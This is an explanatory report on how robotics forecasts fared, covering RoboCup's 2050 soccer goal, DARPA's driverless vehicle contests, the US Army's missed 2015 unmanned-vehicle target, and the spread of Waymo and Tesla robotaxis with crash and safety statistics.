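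The match took place five years before 2030, the date the RoboCup Humanoid League had set in 2014 for games against amateurs, possibly its own technical committee. It does not meet that target, because the League's roadmap calls for a 50-metre field and the largest robots of 2025 played on a 14-metre one. The roadmap also requires the match to be competitive, which is hard to judge without a score. Another of the 2030 tests is "outrunning the president of RoboCup", and its difficulty depends heavily on who is president.

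### What would count as winning?

Deep Blue could win its 1997 chess match fairly no matter how it chose its moves. Soccer is harder to judge because players also use their bodies. Rossi and colleagues imagine a robot on the goal line with the size and shape of the goal, and another that loads the ball into a cannon and fires it into the corner of the goal. Both might be legal under FIFA's rules, but few people would accept the result as a victory at soccer.

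Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010), in *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, proposed rules to prevent this. theScore lists the physical ones. Each robot must have two arms, two legs and at most two cameras, which face forwards. No robot may be larger than the largest human player, or run faster or kick harder than people can. The team may not exceed the best professional team in size, speed, or kicking strength or accuracy, so eleven copies of one perfect player would be illegal. Rossi and colleagues add that the rules would also require teammates to differ somewhat in ability, limit them to sounds that people can hear, and give a robot coach roughly the same position as a human one.

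These choices would affect the date by different amounts:

- **Speed.** A limit would make no difference in 2026, because no soccer robot is close to it. Once robots can outrun people with the ball, a team without a limit could win despite poor tactics. A limit would delay victory until the robots also make decisions about as well as the champions.
- **Strength and precision.** Robots are likely to master shooting before dribbling, because a machine can repeat the same movement very exactly. By 2019 Toyota's engineers had built a stationary basketball robot with what theScore calls unrivalled accuracy at set shots. A soccer team with unlimited power and accuracy could score from its own half and would need few other skills, so these limits probably delay a robot victory more than any of the others. Accuracy would also be hard to police, since somebody would have to measure how well the best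 professionals shoot under pressure.
- **Communication.** The 2026 limit allows a team about ten radio messages per second in a 20-minute match. A ban would cause some delay, but perhaps not much, because B-Human designed its system for a much lower limit and its robots also watch where their teammates are.
- **Coaching.** This would probably matter least. B-Human's robots already choose their own tactics during a match, and Middle Size League teams have experimented with coaching by voice and gesture between plays.

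Rossi and colleagues suggest moving from radio to sound by having organisers switch off some of the robots' wireless links during a match, so that the robots must fall back on audible signals. The signals would not have to be speech, but people are less willing to trust robots whose intentions they cannot follow. Sound fades with distance, so robots on a full-size pitch would also need gestures.

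Rossi and colleagues extend the 2010 rules mainly by asking whether people would agree to play against robots at all. A robot that always avoids a collision will lose the ball to any opponent who runs straight at it. Human drivers already behave more recklessly around self-driving cars, which they expect to put safety first. Rossi and colleagues propose that robots weigh the risk of injury against the benefit of each move and play more assertively against aggressive opponents. People would then have to accept some risk of injury from a robot. If the World Cup winners refused that risk, either the robots would have to play cautiously, which would make them easier to beat, or there would be no match.

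López Frías and Pérez Triviño (2016), in *Will robots ever play sports?*, argue that a robot which seems to play a sport may not really be playing it. López Frías told theScore that playing requires a particular attitude towards the game, as well as having the skills and following the rules. Stone and colleagues disagree, arguing that robots can play soccer if their match against a serious human team is recognisable as soccer. RoboCup's goal only requires the robots to win a game under FIFA's rules, so the objection affects what a victory would mean but not necessarily when it could happen.

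### What people in RoboCup expect

Paetzel-Prüsmann, Rossi and Keijsers (2023), in *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics*, asked people involved in RoboCup when the first full match between humanoid robots and people would take place, and what the score would be in 2050. They sent an online questionnaire to RoboCup's general and league mailing lists, and 39 people answered. The respondents averaged nine and a half years' experience of RoboCup. Seventeen were students and twelve were professors, and sixteen had experience of the Humanoid League.

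The median answer for the first full match was 2040, with a range from 2025 to 2100. One person wrote 9999, which Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues took to mean never. Two others gave dates in the past, which suggests that not everyone understood "full game" the same way.

Of the 39 participants, 27 expected the humans to win a match in 2050, 8 expected the robots to win, and 4 expected a draw. Among those who backed the humans, the median predicted margin was 5 goals but the mean was almost 13, so a few of them must have predicted a rout. Fourteen participants thought the robots would not score. The eight who backed the robots predicted a closer match, with a median margin of 2.5 goals.

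These answers do not mean that robots have a 20 per cent chance of winning. Participants gave a likely score without stating their confidence, so someone who gave the robots a 45 per cent chance might still have predicted a human win. The sample is also small and self-selected. Some participants may have taken 2040 from the league's roadmap, which lists that year for matches against people on a full-size pitch. Most importantly, they answered before bought robots changed the league in 2025 and 2026.

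Participants also ranked twelve research areas by importance and difficulty, and put locomotion first on both lists. The new robots brought the clearest improvement in this area, so the same people might be more optimistic today. Safety came fifth on both lists. Interaction between robots and people came ninth in importance, which is low for a project whose goal is a match against people.

RoboCup's leaders have treated 2050 as a goal rather than a forecast. Stone told theScore in 2019 that the date was an objective, not a prediction, and that researchers should set such dates for after their own retirement. In 2021 he said in the BBC's *Can football-playing robots beat the World Cup winners by 2050?* that a robot victory was "certainly plausible", but that he wouldn't bet much either way. In January 2026 Rossi said that the goal had not changed but the path to it would need adjusting.

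Jacky Baltes, who runs another robot sports federation and helped to write the 2014 roadmap, told theScore that it might take 40 years for a humanoid to beat a child in a race, but only another five or ten to go from there to beating the world champion. Humanoid races have already shown that 40 years was far too pessimistic. The estimate of five or ten years is more doubtful for soccer than for running, because a soccer team has to improve at many things at once. The survey participants seem to have been less hopeful about this stage, since most expected people to still be winning ten years after the median date for a first full match.

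### How many generations of robots are left?

In 2015, Gerndt and colleagues estimated that seven to twelve generations of robots remained before 2050. At the same three to five years per generation, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 allow about five to eight. For robots to speed up from 2 to 9 metres per second in that time, each generation would have to be about 35 per cent faster than the last if there are five generations, or about 21 per cent faster if there are eight.

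Buying robots may shorten a generation considerably, because a manufacturer can spread development costs over many customers. RoboCup now offers teams a selection of robots at a special price. Hasselbring and colleagues had worked with their new robots for less than six months. They could keep much of the software from their old robots, including most of the parts that estimate where the ball and the players are, but they had to replace the parts that detect the ball and other robots and the parts that control movement.

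Rossi told Robohub that a robot may no longer be state of the art after a year or two. If each generation lasts two years, twelve more generations remain before 2050, as many as in the most hopeful estimate made in 2015. But a new model does not always play soccer better. Manufacturers also design humanoids for customers who don't need a robot that can head a ball or survive a tackle, so the teams may have to develop those abilities themselves.

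## What did DARPA's driving contests show, and was the military target behind them met?

DARPA's contests showed that a driverless vehicle could cross 132 miles of desert in 2005 and drive among other cars in a mock town in 2007. But the US armed forces missed their 2015 target by a wide margin, and in late 2026 the Army is still testing prototype combat vehicles that can operate without a crew.

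### What Congress asked for

The U.S. Congress set the target in section 220 of *Public Law 106–398*, the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2001, which took effect in October 2000. The goal was for the armed forces to field enough unmanned technology that "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". Remote-controlled vehicles counted as unmanned.

Congress defined "operational ground combat vehicles" as only those that the Army would buy through its Future Combat System, a planned family of new crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Tanks already in service did not count, so the Army did not have to replace a third of its existing fleet. But the target depended entirely on one programme, whose development did not start until 2003.

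Officials later described the target more broadly. In 2002 the National Academies wrote that Congress had mandated that at least one in three future Army systems be unmanned. In 2012 the military's own robotics office, the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, gave the goal as a third of "all ground systems" in its *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap Addendum*.

Congress also chose the date before it had a cost estimate. The same section required the Secretary of Defense to estimate the costs up to 2030 and explain how the Army would change its plans to reach the goal, by the end of January 2001, three months after the act became law. The section also reserved $100 million for DARPA's joint programmes with the armed forces to demonstrate unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles. The National Academies were unsure whether the technology for unmanned ground vehicles could develop fast enough for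 the Future Combat System, which the Army might need to field as early as 2010.

### Three contests in under four years

DARPA ran two races in the desert and then a contest in traffic, the Urban Challenge, on a disused air base at Victorville, California.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets with traffic |
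| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Prize | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, with $1 million for second place and $500,000 for third |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, of which 4 within the limit | 6 |
| Best result | 7.4 miles | Stanford, 6 hours 54 minutes | Carnegie Mellon, 4 hours 10 minutes |

Sandstorm, a converted military Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, got furthest in 2004, before it left the track on a hairpin bend and got stuck on the bank. In 2005 all but one of the 23 starters got further than Sandstorm had. That is better evidence of progress than Stanford's win, because a single good result could have been luck.

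In both desert races, DARPA gave the teams the route only two hours before the start. It came as a computer file with a long list of GPS points, the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limits. The vehicles had to stay inside the corridor, avoid rocks, posts and ditches, and choose a safe speed, but they never had to work out where to go.

The Urban Challenge required vehicles to drive among one another while obeying California's traffic laws, taking turns at junctions, overtaking stopped cars, merging and parking. Professional drivers in several dozen cars made up the rest of the traffic. Each team received a digital map of the road network in advance and, minutes before the start, a list of the places its vehicle had to visit.

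Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, about 20 minutes ahead of Stanford's Junior, and Virginia Tech's Odin came third. DARPA removed five vehicles, including TerraMax, which had headed for a building. TerraMax was the truck that had finished the 2005 race outside the time limit. The cars from Cornell and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collided at low speed, but both finished.

### What changed between 2004 and 2005

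Stanford did not take part in 2004. Its 2005 car, Stanley, was a Touareg that Volkswagen had modified so that a computer could operate the steering, throttle and brakes. Sebastian Thrun, who led the team, treated the race mainly as a software problem. His paper *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge* credits machine learning and probabilistic modelling for the win. Probabilistic modelling takes account of the likely error in each measurement. The paper *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes how the car used both methods.

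Five laser rangefinders on the car's roof pointed forwards at different angles. Each measured distances along a line across the ground ahead, and as the car moved, these lines built up a three-dimensional map. The software looked for neighbouring points whose heights differed by more than about 15 cm, which probably meant a rock or the edge of a ditch.

This simple test often failed because the car pitched and rolled on rough ground and its estimate of its own tilt was never exact. An error of half a degree shifts the apparent height of a point 20 metres away by about 17 cm (20 × tan 0.5°). That is enough to make flat ground look like an obstacle, and the car may swerve off a good road to avoid it. When the Stanford team tried the test on ground known to be drivable, it marked about an eighth of that ground as blocked.

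The team's solution relied on the tilt error changing gradually. Two measurements taken a few thousandths of a second apart contain almost the same error, so the difference between them is still reliable. The errors may be quite different if the measurements are a second apart, so Stanley's software required stronger evidence of an obstacle when more time had passed between them.

To decide how much stronger the evidence should be, the team had a person drive Stanley through the desert while it recorded its measurements. The software labelled the ground the car had driven over as safe and strips on either side as obstacles, then adjusted its settings until its classifications matched these labels as closely as possible. The labels were imperfect because some of the ground at the sides was safe, but a few hours of driving produced millions of them without anyone marking them by hand. The adjusted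 test raised almost no false alarms.

The lasers could detect obstacles reliably up to about 22 metres away. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers that distance in two seconds, so driving faster with lasers alone would have been dangerous. The team expected to need 35 miles per hour in places, so it added a colour camera that could detect the road up to about 70 metres ahead.

A desert road's colour changes in shade or when the surface goes from gravel to dried mud, so Stanley kept relearning what the road looked like as it drove. It sampled the colours of ground that its lasers had just found safe, then looked for the same colours further ahead in the camera image. The camera affected only the car's speed, so a camera error was unlikely to steer the car into anything. If the camera showed a clear road ahead, Stanley could speed up. Otherwise, it slowed until the lasers could check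 the ground.

Stanley's team spent months driving in the desert before the race, including on parts of the 2004 course, and fixed faults as they appeared. Stanley also learned from a human driver how much to slow down after bumps.

Machine learning explains only part of the improvement. Carnegie Mellon relied much more on human preparation. Its staff spent the two hours before the start going through the route in detail and planning speeds for each stretch, and its two vehicles finished only about 11 and 20 minutes behind Stanley. One of them, H1ghlander, had been leading until its engine lost power. The fourth car to finish within the time limit came from a team with no long record in robotics, backed by a Louisiana insurance company. Several methods were good enough by October 2005, which suggests that an extra year and a half of work and testing mattered at least as much as any single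 technique.

### What the courses left out

The desert races had almost no traffic. DARPA could pause a vehicle to keep it away from another, and its staff kept the public off the course. Both races took place in dry weather and mostly in daylight.

The Urban Challenge added traffic but left out much of what makes a city difficult:

- There were no pedestrians, cyclists or children running after a ball, so the cars did not have to guess what a person on foot was about to do.
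- There were no traffic lights. The digital map also gave the position of the stop signs, so a car could obey one without recognising it.
- The weather was dry and the contest took place in daylight. Rain and low sun interfere with cameras, and heavy rain also affects lasers.
- The roads were on a closed site that DARPA had mapped. Ordinary roads change without notice when somebody digs them up or parks a lorry across a lane.
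- The human drivers were professionals who knew that they were sharing the road with robots.

Even a perfect result would have been weak evidence of safety, because the distances were so short. The six finishers drove about 360 miles in total in the final. American drivers average roughly half a million miles per police-recorded crash. A car that crashed a hundred times as often would still average about 5,000 miles between crashes, so it would probably complete a 60-mile course without one. A developer would have needed many thousands of hours on the road to show that a driverless car was as safe as a human driver.

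### What organisers and winners expected

The people closest to the contests were careful about dates in writing. DARPA's 2006 report to Congress still described driving in cities and near people as a challenge, and the 2007 contest did not test driving near pedestrians. In *A Personal Account of the Development of Stanley*, Thrun (2006) called the car a step towards a technology that "one day, might fundamentally change our lives". He set no deadline and said only that the change might happen, so no later event could prove him wrong.

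These statements cannot count as successful forecasts, nor do they show that the winners promised driverless cars within a few years. Car and technology companies announced bolder dates later. Before 2007 the firm date was the one for military vehicles, which Congress had set more than three years before any vehicle attempted the desert course.

### How the Army missed the one-third target

The Army began developing the Future Combat System in 2003 and planned to equip 15 brigades with it, about a third of its active force at the time. According to *Defense Acquisitions* (2010), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, the Army expected in 2003 to have the first usable equipment after seven and a half years. By 2009 it expected to need twelve years and three months. The first vehicles would therefore have arrived in 2015 at the earliest,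 about when a third of vehicles were supposed to be unmanned. Between 2003 and 2009, the estimated cost rose from about $90 billion to $159 billion.

The Department of Defense cancelled the programme in June 2009, after the Army had spent an estimated $18 billion. The main reason was the design of the crewed vehicles, not weak robots. The designers had given these vehicles lighter armour because they believed better information would keep them out of danger, and the Secretary of Defense thought the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had shown this was a mistake. The Army then ended work on two versions of a larger unmanned vehicle, one for carrying equipment and one for clearing mines.

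Self-driving technology contributed to the failure two years later. The Army had kept the programme's Autonomous Navigation System, which was meant to let unmanned vehicles find their own way, and in 2011 it compared the system with others already available. According to the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, the Army concluded that progress "did not warrant continued investment". The Army also decided that a vehicle to carry equipment for soldiers on foot was now a higher priority. The U.S. Army budget document *FCS Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2013) lists $34.8 million for the remaining work in fiscal year 2012 and nothing from 2013 onwards.

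As the deadline approached, the Army's head of acquisition, Heidi Shyu, admitted that the Army would fall well short of the target. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reports that she called it "pretty aggressive" and said that it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. Congress had expected the change to be nearly complete by April 2015, but U.S. Army's *More ground robots to serve alongside Soldiers soon* (2015) reports that another official, Scott Davis, predicted that month that a new age of ground robots would "soon be here".

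There seems to be no official figure for the share of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles that were uncrewed by 2015. The share is hard to calculate under the legal definition because the Army never fielded the fleet that Congress had in mind. It did field one robot from the Future Combat System, the portable Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle. If that counted as a ground combat vehicle, the share would be 100 per cent, since the Army had stopped developing the programme's crewed vehicles, but Congress clearly did not mean a fleet made up only of portable robots.

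The goal therefore counts as "missed". It would count as "changed before it fell due" if Congress had withdrawn or rewritten it after the cancellation, but in 2012 the robotics office was still promising to help meet it. The Army was even further from meeting the goal if it is read more broadly, as a third of all ground combat vehicles.

The armed forces used many robots in these years, but mostly small ones that operators steered by remote control. They were useful against roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, and in 2012 the Army decided to keep several models after those wars ended. McMillan and McPhee (2014), in *An Analysis of the First Fifteen Years of the Department of Defense*, studied the military's plans for ground robots from 1991 to 2004 and found that protecting soldiers was the most common purpose. A bomb-disposal robot can protect soldiers without driving itself across open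 country, so the Army could benefit from robots long before it had anything like an unmanned tank.

### Unmanned combat vehicles in 2026

The Army's next large attempt was the Robotic Combat Vehicle, which was to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and protect their flanks. Operators in other vehicles would control it, and the Army hoped to make it more autonomous later. The Army planned three sizes in 2019, focused on the lightest in 2023 and switched to a single design in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The Army expected to equip the first unit in fiscal year 2028, thirteen years after the old target date.

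In June 2024, almost nineteen years after five vehicles crossed the desert without a driver, the Army assessed the available software for driving off-road. One official said afterwards that industry was "nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". The desert vehicles had a list of GPS points along a passable route, but a combat vehicle may have to find its own way over ground that nobody has checked while an enemy jams its GPS signal.

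In May 2025 the Army decided to halt the programme, partly because each vehicle would have cost almost $3 million. Minadeo (2025) reported in *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year* that members of the Senate Armed Services Committee still wanted the Army to buy six for $19 million. By August the Army had started a successor with a price limit of $650,000 per vehicle, according to *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*, published by IDGA, a company that organises defence conferences. The limit is less than a quarter of the earlier price and will probably rule out much armour or expensive sensors.

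The XM-30, a replacement for the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, is further along. Its crew will be able to get out and operate it by remote control. The Army has received the first prototypes for testing in autumn 2026 and expects to choose between two manufacturers in mid-2027, according to Feickert and Holcombe, in *The U.S. Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle*. It might count as unmanned under the 2000 law, since remote control was enough to qualify, but the Army is designing it to carry soldiers and will presumably use it that way most of the time.

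Supply trucks are closer to what DARPA's desert races tested, because they mostly follow known routes. The Army has chosen Carnegie Robotics to make its heavy trucks drive themselves and wants to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. Even if it meets that schedule, soldiers will be trying out prototypes more than 21 years after Stanley's win, and regular use will come later. Manufacturers still expect a market. Shephard Media's *AUSA 2026* (2026) lists several large unmanned vehicles on display at that year's Army trade show in Washington, most converted from models with a driver's seat, but notes that the Army has so far offered few concrete opportunities to sell them.

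## How long did driverless cars take after the contests were won?

Almost thirteen years passed between the Urban Challenge of November 2007 and the first taxi service open to the public with no driver in the car. Such taxis took almost six more years to spread to over a dozen American cities. Nobody yet sells a car that can drive itself on any road, although several carmakers promised something close to that by about 2020.

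### From the contest teams to paid rides

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, largely with people from the two best Urban Challenge teams. Sebastian Thrun of Stanford led it, and Chris Urmson, who had directed the technical work on Carnegie Mellon's winning car, joined him. Google's founders challenged the group to have its cars complete ten routes of 100 miles each on public roads in California without the person at the wheel taking over. The cars completed all ten in 2010, less than three years after the contest, in ordinary traffic with pedestrians and traffic lights.

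The group could retry a route after a failure, which a taxi with a passenger cannot do. In October 2015 Google let a blind man, Steve Mahan, ride alone through part of Austin, Texas, as a demonstration. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. Waymo launched a paid service in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, with employees at the wheel. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides there to the public.

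The deployment lag therefore depends on what counts as arrival:

| What counts as arrival | When it happened | Lag after November 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the public rides with nobody at the wheel | October 2015 | 7 years 11 months |
| Anyone in the area can buy such a ride | October 2020 | 12 years 11 months |
| The service runs in more than ten cities | By September 2026 | Between 18 and 19 years |
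| A car can drive itself on any road | Not yet | More than 19 years |

The lag of almost thirteen years best fits the usual meaning of deployment. It is also the most favorable of the commercial figures, because the suburbs of Phoenix have wide roads and dry weather, like the contest site.

Rodney Brooks (2026), a roboticist and professor emeritus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city before Waymo did. Cruise operated in San Francisco and then elsewhere. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road after another car had hit her. GM suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

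### The service in late 2026

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas. In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

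The company does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. Herger cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The ten largest local fleets add up to at least 3,600 cars. A year earlier, in August 2025, the total was about 1,800 cars in five cities, based on estimates quoted by Brooks.

California has the best official figures, because its Public Utilities Commission requires operators to report. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50 per cent more than in September 2025. But rides for the whole quarter fell 3 per cent from the previous quarter, to 4.08 million. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the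 end of July.

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, 47.9 per cent of them without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into new territory. Either way, the mileage is better evidence of how well the cars drive than of whether the business is profitable.

Tesla is far behind Waymo. It launched a service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and started some rides without one in early 2026. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* describes a second car following one of these taxis, possibly with the safety monitor inside. In June 2026, Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reported that Tesla had roughly 50 cars in the city and Waymo had more than 250. By August, all 170 rides that a volunteer tracking project recorded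 there over two weeks had no monitor in the car, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile on 3 September, when Waymo had driven more than 200 million, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

### How much people still help

A Waymo car that cannot determine how to proceed can request help from a remote assistant. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, likens the assistant's job to air traffic control. In its example, a car cannot detect which lane past an obstruction is open, so the assistant looks at the car's camera images and replies that the left lane is clear. The car checks this advice against its own sensor data and may reject it.

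There are too few assistants for them to be driving the cars in the ordinary sense. When Waymo had about 3,000 cars covering some 4 million miles a week, about 70 assistants were on duty at a time. If they had been steering, each would have had to drive about 340 miles every hour.

For years, the main unknown in the argument about whether the cars are driverless was how often they need help. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that robotaxis were believed to call on a person "every few miles". The California figures suggest a much lower rate for Waymo. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, about one every 200 miles. This count probably excludes advice a car received without stopping.

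A trip with remote advice is not fully autonomous by the standard of DARPA's desert races. But there were only about four stops for every 100 rides, some of them while the car was empty, so at least 96 per cent of the rides had no such stop.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, argues in *Rethinking “driverless cars”* that a car which often calls a remote centre is only semi-autonomous, and that the arrangement is "basically just driver assist" with the assistant outside the car. He was writing about Cruise, whose cars needed help about every five miles. The essay *When robocars must be perfect, and when they need not be* disagrees, arguing that occasional remote help is no disappointment. Marcus's description fits a car that needs help several times an hour better than one that needs it every 200 miles. Stayton (2015) had already argued in *Driverless Dreams* that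 automated driving is more of a hybrid of people and machines than the word "driverless" implies.

The bigger weakness of remote help is that many cars may need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but also to ask remote staff for confirmation in some cases. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and waiting cars blocked junctions until the company paused the service. A contest with eleven vehicles could not have revealed this problem, because it arises only when a large fleet shares a small staff.

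### From one good run to a safe car

Most of the lag is easier to understand after a calculation. Suppose a car has a probability *p* of causing or suffering a fatal crash in each mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below *p*, a developer needs a faultless run so long that a car with risk *p* would manage it only one time in twenty:

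(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *n* is 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, gives the same figure. The study later appeared in a journal as Kalra and Paddock (2016), *Driving to safety*. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

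By the same rule, a faultless run over the 60 miles of the Urban Challenge shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a car fails less than once every 20 miles. If Google's cars had completed all ten of their routes at the first attempt, that would have ruled out only failure rates above one in 333 miles.

Driving 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies, and only to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

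Fortune (2016) quotes Susan Paddock, who co-wrote the study, as saying in April 2016 that the most any developer had driven autonomously was about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. By the rule of three, 1.3 million miles without a death would rule out only death rates more than about 200 times the human rate. So when carmakers announced their boldest dates, in 2016 and 2017, nobody could have known from road tests alone whether the cars were close to safe enough.

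Developers can learn faster by running simulations, staging dangerous situations on closed tracks, or counting minor crashes, which are far more common than deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) also points out that driverless cars might become as good as the average driver sooner if companies put them on the road before they reach that level, though a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry altogether.

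### What the crash records show

At the human rate, about two deaths would be expected over Waymo's 200 million miles. The record would fall short of 275 million miles even with no deaths, and there has been at least one. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human rate counts deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

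The evidence on injuries is clearer. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas. It covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer with serious or fatal injuries.

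These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the study has limits. The researchers worked for Waymo. Serious crashes are rare, so the 85 per cent figure is based on few events and has a wide margin of error. The human rate is an estimate, because many people never report minor crashes. The study compared driving on ordinary streets in cities with little or no snow, so its results do not carry over to freeways or snowy winters.

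California's figures for the third quarter of 2026 list 201 Waymo collisions, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters that Hubbard compares. That is about three times human drivers' rate of police-recorded crashes, but the California count includes any contact, however slight, and people rarely report minor collisions to the police.

Tesla's record is too short to judge. Before its July 2026 update, the company claimed no notable incidents in about 380,000 unsupervised miles. An average human driver would have nearly an even chance of driving that far without a police-recorded crash.

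### Dated forecasts and what became of them

The best-known collection of forecasts about driverless cars is a chart of twenty predictions by industry executives, which Brooks (2023) dates to March 2017. By Brooks's count, eighteen had reached their target dates by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

That record is dismal, but Brooks judges the forecasts by a strict definition of driverless, and a chart of executives' promises leaves out cautious people. The table below draws on a wider group. It includes Musk's April 2019 forecast, which Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* quotes from a press report, and two forecasts that were too pessimistic.

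| Made | Forecaster | Claim | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google, at the signing of a California law | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Met on time with an employee at the wheel, in a public trial near Phoenix; met late without one |
| August 2013 | Nissan, in a press release | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | Missed |
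| January 2014 | IHS Automotive, a market research firm | Cars that only the computer can drive will arrive around 2030 | About 2030 | Met early, as taxis: Zoox was carrying the public in Las Vegas by 2025 |
| 2014 | Audi | Driverless cars | 2016 | Missed |
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google, in a TED talk | His eleven-year-old son will not need a driving licence at sixteen | About 2019 | Missed |
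| August 2016 | Ford, in a press release | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels or pedals, working in a ride service | 2021 | Missed |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft, in an essay | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed |
| November 2017 | General Motors, to investors | Driverless taxis in dense cities | 2019 | Met late, in 2022, on a small scale; closed since |
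| January 2018 | Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber, at Davos | Self-driving cars in real service with Uber in about 18 months | Mid-2019 | Missed with Uber's own cars; met late with Waymo's |
| January 2018 | Rodney Brooks, on his blog | No driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up point in a major US city before 2032 | 2032 | Too cautious by about eight years, if remote help is allowed |
| March 2018 | Waymo and Jaguar, in a press release | Up to 20,000 driverless Jaguars within two years of the start of production | About 2022 | Missed; Waymo had 1,500 in May 2025 |
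| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla, to investors | A million Teslas with self-driving hardware, ready to work as robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |

Bold forecasts are more likely to become well known, as these did, so the proportion that missed is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Some of these statements were also promises by companies that wanted investors or recruits. Urmson said his team was *committed* to sparing his son the driving test, which makes his date closer to an aspiration than a forecast.

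Most of the carmakers and ride companies that missed their forecasts had predicted a product at scale, such as a mass-produced model or the majority of rides. Brin forecast only that ordinary people would experience the technology, and he came closest. A forecaster who had seen a car drive a hundred miles unaided could reasonably expect public trials within a few years. Mass production also required companies to make failures rare, cut the cost of the sensors, persuade regulators and staff a support operation.

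Companies have sometimes changed the meaning of a claim after its deadline. Musk had promised "full self-driving" for 2019. Mind Matters (2020), a commentary site, complains that by the end of that year he was using the phrase for a car that might complete a journey without interruption, while Tesla still told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The new definition does not change whether the original claim was met.

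One of Musk's more recent predictions missed by less than his earlier ones, but another did not. He said that Tesla would remove the safety monitors from its whole Austin fleet by the end of 2025, and it apparently did so about eight months late. He also said that Tesla would have 500 cars in Austin by the same date, but it had only about 50 there in June 2026.

Pessimists have misjudged the technology too. In January 2024, soon after California ordered Cruise off its streets, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics of robotaxis as vindicated. It quoted Brooks's warning that another "AI winter" (a collapse in funding and interest) might be "just around the corner". But the order did not apply to Waymo, which has since expanded from a few cities to 14.

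### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to review it every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" (NET) a given year, and a few also have a "by" date. He updates only his comments, so readers can check his scoring against the original predictions.

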